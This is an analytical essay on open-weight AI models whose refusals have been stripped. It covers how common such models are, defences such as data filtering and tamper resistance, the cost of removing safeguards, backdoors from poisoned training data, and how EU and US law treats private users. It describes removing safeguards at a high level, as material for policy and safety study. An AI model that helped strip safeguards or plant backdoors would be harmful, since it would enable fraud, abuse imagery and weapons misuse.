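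A more recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates new alterations from copies. It searched the same site for telltale words, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific producers had published. An AI model classified 12,360 of the 17,727 candidates as connected with safeguard removal. Of these, only 3,471 were original uncensored models, while 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were mixtures of several models, and 178 were datasets that the study classed as malicious.

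There are more than two compressed copies for every original. Volunteers make these copies, which saves home users a technical step. Altered models are also harder to withdraw because the copies stay available if the site or the original publisher deletes the first version.

The similar totals for 2025 and 2026 do not show that growth had stopped. At 872 a month, another 18 months would have added almost 16,000 models. The later study probably used a narrower definition, since the earlier one counted at least one ordinary base model. Keyword searches also miss altered models that are not labelled as altered, and several entries may contain the same weights. The counts show that thousands of altered models are easy to find, but not how many people use them or for what.

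*Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 software projects that build in, recommend or default to such a model. Someone who installs one of these programs may not know that its model lacks refusals.

Both studies counted only language models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Much of this misuse evidently depends on models that someone has altered and shared.

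### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge a model learns by filtering its pretraining data. In the most encouraging experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used several stages of screening to remove text related to biological threats, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences added after pretraining. Filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

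The filtering also took little computing. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, put it at less than 1 percent of the amount needed to train the model. The main drawback was that the filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

An attacker who removes the refusals from an ordinary model gains access to everything it learned. If dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, the attacker must first find that material and then train the model on it. Someone who could collect and judge a large body of specialist text on biological weapons would have less need of the model's help, so filtering is most useful against novices.

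In O'Brien's experiment, filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it. So much of the benefit of filtering disappears if the removed documents are on the open internet. Casper and colleagues also report that a version of filtering OpenAI's researchers tried on the company's gpt-oss models was ineffective. They conclude that success may depend on details of the method. Developers seldom publish those details, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

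According to Casper and colleagues, the approach works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has done little to prevent offensive language or to keep models from learning narrower scientific topics. It is also unclear whether developers could remove the knowledge needed to attack computers while keeping the knowledge needed to defend them. Bengio and colleagues also point out a commercial obstacle, since customers pay for models that are good at programming.

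For fraud, developers have no distinct body of dangerous text to remove, because writing a scam letter takes the same skills as writing any other letter. Developers do try to remove illegal images from the training data of image models. But models can sometimes combine what they learned from harmless examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful abilities could emerge from filtered data. Filtering therefore offers the most protection against biological misuse, and much less against the crimes that private individuals are known to commit with AI.

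### Training against tampering

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. In one method, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how quickly its safeguards fail, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Many rounds of this should slow a real attacker's progress. A related method, unlearning, trains a pretrained model to lose particular dangerous knowledge.

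These methods have a poor record. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. Such a small number suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge and leaves it in the weights. The filtered models in O'Brien's experiment had never learned the material, which would explain why they needed so much more training.

Tests can overstate how durable a safeguard is. A team that simulates certain attacks in training and then tests against similar ones will get a good result, but an outsider can try something else. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes to an attack could defeat prominent defences whose inventors had reported them to be durable.

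*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make such tests comparable. According to the paper, existing studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so readers cannot tell which defences are promising. Its tests apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including base models, models trained to follow instructions, and models with added defences. The tampering includes both hostile attacks and innocent fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. Common tests should make weak defences easier to recognise, but they can only include attacks that someone has already thought of. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which appeared three months later, reported the finding stated in its title.

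Tamper resistance can at most make safeguards more expensive to remove, so its value depends on how freely people share altered copies. Suppose a new defence raised the price of altering GLM-5.3 from $1,200 to $120,000. Almost no private person would pay that, but a criminal group or a state might. If it then published the altered model and 10,000 people downloaded it, the cost would come to $12 per download. A higher price reduces the number of people who can make an altered copy and may delay the first one, which gives defenders more time, but it hardly matters to anyone else once a copy is public.

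Strong tamper resistance could also defeat part of the purpose of publishing weights. Hospitals, researchers and speakers of small languages want open-weight models partly because they can fine-tune them. To preserve this benefit, a defence has to block harmful fine-tuning while allowing the rest, and attackers will try to make harmful training look harmless.

### Testing an altered version before release

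Because someone will probably remove the refusals, the developer can do it first and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers removed the refusals and also trained versions of the model to perform as well as possible on biological and hacking tasks, as a skilled attacker might. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk in both fields. They were slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that they did not substantially advance what such models could do, and it published the weights.

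Testing a model with its refusals removed is more informative than testing the finished model with them on. Developers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have answered, and refusals are the part most likely to disappear. Testing without them can also show that a model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, in which case how easily people can remove the safeguards matters much less.

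But the test measures only what the developer's team achieved in the time available. Outsiders can keep working for years with better tools and techniques than existed at release, so the real worst case may be worse than the measured one. Comparing each model only with the best one already available would also let through the series of small increases that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about. A fixed standard, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a particular dangerous task, would avoid this. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to act at lower capability levels than developers of closed ones, because open-weight developers cannot add controls after release.

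The test also has to come before release. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 was a partial test of this kind, but it appeared on 29 September, a month after Z.ai had published the weights. It could warn defenders and influence decisions about later models, but by then nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3. A test before release, whether voluntary or required by law, protects the public only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights when the result is bad.

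### What skill and cost still prevent

Removing safeguards takes some expertise, but running a published copy without them is hardly more difficult than the five-minute setup Hunt described, and it needs no better computer than an unaltered model of the same size and format. Skill and cost therefore prevent very few people who already own a gaming card from running altered models that fit on it.

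The largest models are still harder to use. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Someone who downloads a published altered copy can skip the fine-tuning but still needs a costly workstation or a rented server. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per GPU hour, so a server with eight GPUs would cost around $16 an hour, which many fraudsters could afford. But renting gives up some privacy, because the cloud company knows who paid, so a person who wants complete privacy and one of the strongest altered models must still spend a lot of money. That cost will fall as smaller models become as capable.

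Users of altered copies also have to trust whoever made them. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people handle a model, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to particular phrases. Ordinary users have no practical way to check for this. The danger may deter a cautious criminal, but probably not many people, since a copy that thousands have used without complaint will seem safe enough.

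Skill still limits what people can do with a model's answers. Someone without the knowledge of the professional who ran Anthropic's browser trials might get a plausible exploit that fails, or not see how to use one that works, although each generation of models needs less human direction. Downloading a model also doesn't remove the practical obstacles to biological work. But people need almost no expertise to judge fraudulent letters and abusive images, so for these an altered copy on a home computer is nearly as useful to an ordinary user as to an expert.

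## How the EU AI Act treats private users

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a private person who runs a downloaded model usually has none. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the EU market, or puts a system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A hospital that runs diagnostic software is a deployer, but a patient who describes her symptoms to a model on her laptop is not, however capable the model is.

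Two provisions exempt private users from deployers' obligations. Article 3(4) defines a deployer to exclude anyone using a system in "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) exempts natural persons (people, not companies) from those obligations when their activity is "purely personal" and non-professional. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to either provision.

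Article 3(4) excludes people who use an AI system privately from the definition of a deployer, so rules that name deployers do not apply to them, including any that the EU adds later. Read literally, Article 2(10) repeats this exclusion when it exempts private users from deployers' obligations. It also makes clear that the exemption covers only those obligations, so the Act still applies to the system and to the company that supplies it.

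The wording also differs, since only Article 2(10) contains the word "purely". Someone who uses a model to write a residents' association's newsletter isn't working, but her activity isn't purely personal either. She might not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(10) and still have no duties, because she doesn't fit the definition of a deployer.

The personal use exemption removes few duties that would limit most of the misuse regulators worry about. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and sometimes assess the effects on fundamental rights. Deployers must also label deepfakes, and they may not use AI for the practices that Article 5 bans. None of these rules forbids anyone to write an exploit or ask about a pathogen. If the EU deleted both provisions that exempt personal use, someone attacking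 companies from home would face no new AI Act duty that made much difference, and criminal law would apply to them as before.

Article 5 bans the use of AI systems that deceive people into seriously harmful decisions, which could cover some fraud, such as a chatbot that talks victims out of their savings. But someone who does this regularly for money isn't acting privately, so the personal use exemption wouldn't apply. The exemption matters most for sexual images, which Article 5 has covered since December 2026, because people often make them for private reasons.

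### Where private activity ends

Section 2.5.4 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contains the most detailed official reading of the exemption. The Commission considers an activity professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or does it as part of a trade, business or freelance job. Selling one AI-generated picture would probably not count, but earning a steady income from such pictures would. Freelance journalists and doctors are deployers when they use AI in their work. The Act also covers employees' use of AI under an employer's control, but the employer is then the deployer.

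The Commission's example of private use is a person who uses facial recognition at home to control who comes in. She remains exempt even if she has to pass footage to the police. Mr Ryneš, by contrast, lost the household exemption from data protection law because his camera filmed public space. The AI Act's test is who is acting and why, and neither provision mentions place or the effect on other people.

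In another example, an autistic person uses a system that recognises other people's emotions. The user has no duties, but the product is still high-risk, so its provider must meet all the requirements for such products. The Commission describes the Act's logic as market-based. The EU passed most of the Act under its power to regulate the internal market, which helps explain why the Act covers suppliers and professional users but largely doesn't cover what people do at home.

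The guidelines also exclude crime from the exemption. The Commission argues that criminal activities are never purely personal, even if the offender does not seek or make money. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection or consumer law, does not remove the exemption, but those laws still apply.

The Commission has good reason for this position, since an exemption meant for domestic life should not shelter serious wrongdoing, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the household exemption narrowly. But neither provision of the Act mentions crime. The Commission's argument also depends on the word "purely", which is missing from the definition of a deployer. Committing a crime out of private spite may not be a purely personal activity, but it is hard to see why it would not be a personal, non-professional one. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges,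 and only the Court can settle the point.

The Commission's reading would also make the reach of an EU-wide law depend on national criminal codes. *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, a position paper by the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, noted that sexual deepfakes were not yet a separate offence in Germany, though the justice ministry was drafting a bill. Two people in different member states could therefore make the same image for the same reason, and only one of them would be a deployer.

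### Open-source systems and open models

Two further exclusions concern open releases and are easily confused with the exemption for private users. One of them, Article 2(12), exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are supplied as high-risk systems or fall under Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which prints the old and new texts together, shows that the 2026 amendments also left this exclusion in place. It depends on the licence, not on who the user is, so a bank can benefit from it. The licence must let people freely use, change and redistribute the software, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

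The other exemption covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, does not have to prepare the documentation but must still adopt the policy and publish the summary.

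This relief does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

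GLM-5.3 may fall below that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token of text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights at a time, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 42 trillion tokens, a lot even for a large recent model. Later stages of training also count toward the total, and the Commission can apply the heavier rules to a model below the threshold. Until it does, a model that builds working browser exploits could qualify for the lighter rules.

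A person who merely runs a model at home has no duties under the Act, so neither relief changes his position. Both affect him indirectly, by changing how much safety work the law requires before he can download the weights.

### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Articles 2(10) and 3(4) concern only deployers, so a private person who became a provider would have a provider's duties. A person can become a provider by altering a model. Under Article 25, a person counts as the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

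Under separate Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

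Removing safeguards takes far less computing than this. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a common data-centre chip, the total was:

2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

If Z.ai trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the original training took about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier would become a provider by using a third of that, 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is about 300 times what Anthropic used. At the same prices, this would cost about $1.3 million, whereas Anthropic spent $4,400. Even the lowest substitute threshold, a third of 10²³, is four times Anthropic's total. Some people remove refusals by editing the weights directly, which requires hardly any training.

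A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find people who have in effect built a new model and should document it, but it is poorly suited to finding those who have made a model more dangerous. A company that spent millions teaching GLM-5.3 new languages could become a provider, while someone who removed its refusals for $4,400 would not.

A person becomes the provider of a model only if they place it on the market, so someone who alters a model and keeps it to themselves does not become its provider, however much computing power they use. The definition is wider for AI systems because it also covers putting a system into service, which under the Act includes first supply "for own use". Someone who builds a tool for their own use that makes banned images could therefore count as its provider.

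### The bans on sexual images

The Digital Omnibus added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

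Published accounts give different impressions of who the bans apply to. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes the ban as prohibiting certain AI-generated content, which sounds as if it applies to anyone who makes such an image. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates deployers with "users", which a reader could take to include everybody. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the bans in terms of the conditions for companies that supply such systems. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) separates the conditions for providers from those for deployers, which is the right way to read the regulation.

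Article 5 first bans the supply and use of these systems without specifying whom the bans cover. A new paragraph, 1a, then narrows both bans. Use is illegal only where "the deployer" uses the system for the purpose of making such material. Article 3(4) excludes private users from the definition of a deployer, so on the face of the text, a person who makes an intimate fake at home for private reasons does not break the ban.

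A comparison with the open-source exclusion supports this reading. Article 2(12) expressly keeps Article 5 in force for open-source systems, but Article 2(10) has no such exception for private users. The legislature could have added one in July 2026, when it wrote a ban on use and amended other parts of Article 2, but it did not.

The recitals, which explain the legislature's reasons but do not bind by themselves, support the same reading. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces them in full. Recital 12 describes the ban on use in terms of deployers throughout. As described there, the ban covers a deployer who gets around a system's safeguards or misuses a lawful system, but not one who produces such an image by accident or uses an unsafe system for something lawful. Recitals 10 to 16, which concern the bans, do not mention private users. Recital 11 gives the aim as protecting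 women and children, and exempting a vengeful former partner fits badly with that. But it also refers to "nudification" applications and abuse at scale, which suggests that the legislature was thinking mainly of suppliers.

The answer could be different if, as the Commission holds, a criminal act is never purely personal. Anyone who commits a crime by making such an image would then be a deployer and would also break the ban. That would cover most people who make child abuse material, since EU law requires member states to punish its production. For images of adults, the answer would depend on whether national law punishes making the image or only publishing it. Recital 15 notes that the banned conduct may also be criminal and requires member states not to punish anyone twice for it. This is compatible with either reading, because a company can commit such crimes too.

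The supply side of the ban might also cover some private users. A man who builds his own nudification program and uses it at home arguably puts a system into service for his own use. If that makes him a provider, the exemption for deployers does not help him. But the definition of a provider requires him to do this under his own name or trademark, which hardly describes private use at home. The Commission's examples of in-house systems all involve organisations. A court could still treat him as a provider, but that would stretch the text.

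The best reading is therefore that the bans do not apply to a private person who makes an image of an adult without committing a crime. If he does commit a crime, the Commission would probably treat him as bound by the bans, though the text supports that reading less strongly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans. The Commission has since drafted an addition to the guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives 8 January 2027 as the end of the consultation.

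Providers have clearer duties. A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material without "significant technical modification". Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief, but wanted it drafted so that it would not apply to legitimate uses. The final text excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual act shown, and recital 12 also excludes cartoonish depictions.

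These conditions are easier to apply to an app than to downloadable weights. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Only the effects of cleaned data and refusal training are certain to carry over to a downloaded model. The recital also covers foreseeable circumvention, but only where it requires no significant technical modification, and under it, what a provider can reasonably correct depends on how the system was released. It is unclear whether fine-tuning away the refusals counts as a significant modification, especially when the user only downloads a copy that somebody else has altered.

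### A neighbour's picture

To see how the duties apply, suppose a man in an EU country downloads an open-weight image model, alters it, makes a realistic nude picture of his neighbour, posts the picture, shares the altered weights and finally sells access to the model.

| What he does | His role under the AI Act | His duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model at home | None | None |
| Alters it to remove its refusals | Probably none | Probably none |
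| Makes the picture | None on the text; deployer on the Commission's view if this is a crime | If a deployer, not to use AI for this purpose |
| Posts the picture | The same | If a deployer, also to disclose that it is artificial |
| Shares the altered weights free of charge | Usually none for a hobbyist | None, unless he supplies a working system commercially |
| Sells access | Provider | Not to supply the system; to mark outputs as AI-generated |

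He takes on no duties by altering the model because he stays far below the one-third threshold and has not given the model to anyone. The Commission expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards, but he isn't a deployer. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, so even if he planned to release his version later, he could work on it freely until then.

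Making the picture and his purpose in doing so both fall within the ban on use, but the ban does not apply to him if he is not a deployer. His neighbour could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but the authority would first have to show that the Act applied to him. A complaint under criminal or civil law would often help her more.

Posting the picture harms her much more, but it may not change whether the ban applies to him, because the ban concerns the use of an AI system and he had finished using it before he posted anything. If he made the picture in order to publish it, an authority could argue that the whole activity was never purely personal. National criminal law may then strengthen the case, because a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such fakes where this is likely to cause serious harm. On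 the Commission's view he would then be a deployer, and Article 50 would require him to disclose that the image is artificial. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission adopted final guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July. Labelling the picture would not make it lawful and would do little to help the neighbour.

A private user who uploads altered weights places them on the market under the Act, even if the download is free, but only if he does so in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not normally treat occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial. Someone who uploads altered models every week and collects donations or advertising income has a much weaker case for being treated as non-commercial.

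Even a commercial uploader may fall outside the Article 5 bans if he shares only a model's weights. The bans apply to AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. He also has no duties as the modifier of a model, because his changes fall below the one-third threshold. If he packages the weights in a ready-to-use program and supplies it commercially, he becomes the provider of a banned system, and an open-source licence does not exempt him.

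Selling access removes most of the doubt, because he now supplies a system for money under his own name. The system readily makes intimate fakes and has no safeguards to prevent this, so the Act forbids him to offer it at all. Customers who use the site for private reasons are in the same position as he was when he made the picture of his neighbour. They are not deployers unless the Commission's view of crime applies to them.

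The maximum fine can be higher for a private person than for a small business. The Commission says the maximum for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a business, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. According to Jarovsky, small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two figures. If the man's site took in €50,000 a year and counted as a small business, his maximum fine would be €3,500. If he sold nothing but counted as a deployer because his picture was a crime, the turnover limit would not apply and his maximum would be €35 million. The schedule was evidently written with companies in mind. No authority is likely to fine a private person anything close to €35 million, and member states can provide for other penalties.

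The man's duties under the Act are therefore doubtful when he makes and posts the picture, which is when the neighbour is harmed. They become clear only when he goes into business.

### American laws on frontier developers

American laws on the most advanced models don't apply to private users, so no exemption is needed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 28 million GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed above and cost $56 million at $2 per GPU-hour. These developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

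A person who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it does not become a frontier developer, because the law counts only the computing power that person uses or intends to use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places its duties on large developers. Neither law contains duties for users, so to cover private users, either state would have to write new duties rather than repeal an exemption.

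## The household exemption in data protection law

Unlike the American laws on frontier developers, which apply to a handful of companies, the GDPR applies to any person or organisation that processes personal data by computer. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including a photograph, and processing means almost anything one can do with it, such as collecting, storing, altering or publishing it. Without the household exemption, someone who used a model on their laptop to sort photographs of friends would need a legal ground for doing so. They would also have to tell their friends about it and answer requests to see or delete the data.

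Under the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply when an individual, as opposed to a company, processes data for a "purely personal or household activity". This exempts the processing from the whole regulation, whereas the AI Act's exclusion does not exempt personal use from the whole Act. Recital 18 of the GDPR adds that the activity must have no connection to a professional or commercial activity. Its examples are correspondence, keeping addresses, and social networking in the course of private life.

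The recital's last sentence applies the GDPR to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for private processing. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud company that stores a woman's family photographs must therefore comply with the GDPR, even though she is exempt. According to van de Sloot, the recital's sentence came from the data protection authorities, who had insisted for years that a citizen's exemption should not benefit anyone else. The law could exempt private people because it still bound the companies they relied on.

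### Four judgments

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, set the limits of the exemption mainly in four cases. All four concern the 1995 directive, but the GDPR repeats the directive's wording.

The CJEU first ruled on the exemption in the case of Mrs Lindqvist. Its press release *The Court rules for the first time* (2003) reports that in 1998 she set up web pages at home for parishioners preparing for confirmation. She described 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450), partly for processing health data. Sweden argued that EU law did not cover a private, non-commercial home page. The Court disagreed, and neither Lindqvist's good intentions nor her lack of profit brought her within the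 exemption. In a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, the Court limited the exemption to activities "in the course of private or family life", which clearly did not include publishing data to "an indefinite number of people".

The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) records that Mr Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in October 2007, after years of attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. He published none of the recordings, and only he had access to them. Within two days somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the recording made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming passers-by without their consent and failing to inform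 them or report the system.

The CJEU reasoned that exceptions to a fundamental right must be limited to what is strictly necessary, and that the legislature had exempted only "purely" personal activity. A camera that covers even part of a public space is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner, so the exemption does not apply. Letters and address books remain exempt even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. The Court added that the law could take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family, so his camera could still be lawful, but he had to justify it.

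The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching from door to door. As a memory aid for later visits, they wrote down strangers' names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances without telling them. The Witnesses argued that this took place in a domestic setting, the home of the person they visited. The Court replied that the exemption depends on the activity of the person who processes the data. Preaching is directed at people outside the faith, and its protection under freedom of religion does not make it purely personal. The preachers also passed some data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits. The Court regarded this as giving access to a potentially unlimited number of people, a view van de Sloot considers far-fetched.

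In *Sergejs Buivids* (CJEU, 2019), Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement, then posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose misconduct. The CJEU held that data protection law applies even to a single recording and protects officers on duty, and that posting the video without restricting access put it outside the household exemption. But Buivids might still benefit from the lighter rules for journalism, which are not limited to professional journalists.

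The Jehovah's Witnesses judgment combines the tests from the earlier cases. An activity is not purely personal if its purpose is to make data available to an unrestricted number of people, or if it extends even partly into public space and is therefore directed outwards from the private sphere. A person can therefore lose the exemption through how they collect data as well as how they share it.

The rule is firmer on publishing personal data than on collecting it. If everyone who recorded something in public lost the exemption, the GDPR would cover holiday videos. But in guidance that van de Sloot describes, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities, exempts a tourist who films his holiday and shows the video only to family and friends, and a mountain biker who records her descent to watch at home. Van de Sloot also asks why the regulation should bind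 a person who happens to film a limping neighbour but not one who describes the limp in an email.

He even suggests that the GDPR may have overruled the Court on publication, because members of Parliament tried to write the "indefinite number" test into the new law and failed. This inference is weak because the legislature kept the operative words and may have left their interpretation to the Court. The Court applied the same test again in 2018 and 2019, though still under the old directive.

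### Four uses of a local model

A woman who asks a local model what her sister has written to her about an inheritance is dealing with her own correspondence, so the household exemption applies even if the sister mentions other relatives. If she uses the same laptop and model to process messages from customers of her business, the exemption does not apply because the processing is connected to her work.

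It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a man has the model build a file on his former partner from her public posts, showing where she goes, whom she meets and when she is away. He publishes nothing, but like Ryneš he collects data from outside his home, and like the Witnesses he keeps notes on someone without her knowledge. However, reading a public web page differs from filming a public footpath, and none of the four judgments concerned someone who only read what others had posted. The data protection authorities once left open whether people who collect data from open databases for personal activities could be exempt.

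The Court's adviser in Ryneš's case proposed a criterion that fits this example better, though his opinion was not binding. He described personal activities as those that do not significantly intrude on the personal sphere of others, and he did not consider systematic surveillance to identify people purely personal, even inside a house. By that standard, the man could read his former partner's posts and ask for a summary, but he could not run a program that checked her accounts every hour and logged her movements.

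Latvia's data protection law has a comparable limit for home cameras. Its exemption does not cover large-scale surveillance of public space, or cases in which "technical aids are used for structuring of information". A language model that turns scattered posts into a timetable structures information in this way. An authority would probably succeed against the hourly program, but its case against a single summary would be doubtful.

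A man who makes an intimate deepfake of a woman from photographs she gave him, and keeps it on his own computer, is very probably exempt from the GDPR. *Deepfakes and the GDPR*, an explainer by the consultancy Privacy Company, places both making a deepfake and sharing it within one's personal circle outside the regulation. If he had copied the photographs from her public profile, an authority could use the Ryneš judgment to argue that he had reached outside his private sphere. Whether the GDPR applied would then depend on where he got the photographs, which has little to do with the harm to her.

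The limit on the size of a personal circle is also unclear. A message to two friends is ordinary correspondence, but sharing the picture in an online group that anyone may join would probably end the exemption, because such a group is hard to distinguish from the Jehovah's Witnesses' congregations.

A man who posts a fake picture of his former partner on an open website certainly falls outside the household exemption, and after the Buivids judgment one upload is enough. She can then demand that he delete it, and often that the platform delete it too. Whether he also broke the rules by making the picture depends on what he intended at the time, which he alone may know, because the Court's test is based on the purpose of the activity. Making it was never purely personal if he meant to post it, but if he only decided to post it a year later, he was exempt until then.

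The Court's test works well for publication and observation, which affect other people immediately and usually leave something for a regulator to find, such as a web page or a camera. It works poorly for private preparation. Ryneš had to answer to a regulator for a security camera, but a man with an intimate fake on his disk has no duties under the GDPR until he shares it widely. Van de Sloot points out that it is too late by then. Thousands of people may see a video within hours, and anyone who has copied it can put it back online. The same is true of a cloned voice that someone makes from old voicemails and keeps until he wants to humiliate the speaker.

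The exemption has little effect on most other misuse of local models. A person who writes an exploit or asks about a pathogen need not process anyone's personal data, so the GDPR would hardly matter even without the exemption. A fraudster who uses a model to profile his victims does process personal data, but he would find it hard to claim that the activity is purely personal, because he does it regularly, for money, and with the intention of contacting strangers.

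### When there is no company

Recital 18 works best when the user depends on a service. If the man uploads his former partner's photograph to a website that produces nude images, the company that runs the site is bound by the GDPR even if he is exempt. The company needs a legal ground for processing her picture, which it would struggle to find, and it must deal with her request for deletion. An authority can order it to stop, which also protects other women whose pictures customers might upload. The company's records may also show who made the image.

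If he runs the model on his laptop, nobody else processes the picture. The recital keeps the GDPR in force only for suppliers that are already controllers or processors, and supplying a tool does not by itself give a developer either role, even if publishing the weights gave him the means in the everyday sense. A developer that never learns what people do with its model does not normally decide why anyone processes the woman's photograph, and does not process it on anyone's behalf. The manufacturer of Ryneš's camera was in much the same position.

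A victim might rely on the CJEU's Jehovah's Witnesses judgment to argue that a model's developer is a joint controller. The court held that someone who influences processing for his own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, can be a controller jointly with others, even if he has no access to the data and gives no written instructions. A developer clearly influences what its model can do. But the Witnesses' religious community organised the preaching, allocated areas to the preachers, kept records about them and published guidance on taking notes. An ordinary developer of an open-weight model does nothing comparable for the people who download it.

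The argument would be stronger against someone who publishes a model for undressing women in photographs, runs a forum for its users and advises them on which photographs to choose. That person encourages a particular kind of processing and may profit from the attention. A court would still have to decide that general advice to strangers helps determine how each of them processes data, a conclusion the judgment permits but does not require.

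The victim can get less help from the other companies involved. The site that distributes the weights may hold personal data about the people who download them, but it never receives her photograph. If the man rents a computer in a data centre, the cloud company does store the picture, but it is a processor without a controller, and people can exercise their data rights mainly against controllers. If he uses his own laptop, she usually has no company to ask for deletion.

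Repealing the household exemption would give the man legal duties, but the authority would still have no company to act against. It would have to find him and every other user separately, whereas one order against a website can stop all its customers. Most of this loss of enforcement power occurs because he can run the model himself. The exemption adds to it when the authority already knows who he is and what he has made.

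### Whether to narrow the exemption

Van de Sloot argues for narrowing the exemption, using the example of a private deepfake. If the GDPR covered making and keeping such a video, authorities could deal with it before it spread. One might also want to forbid the behaviour because it is wrong in itself, whether or not anyone sees the result.

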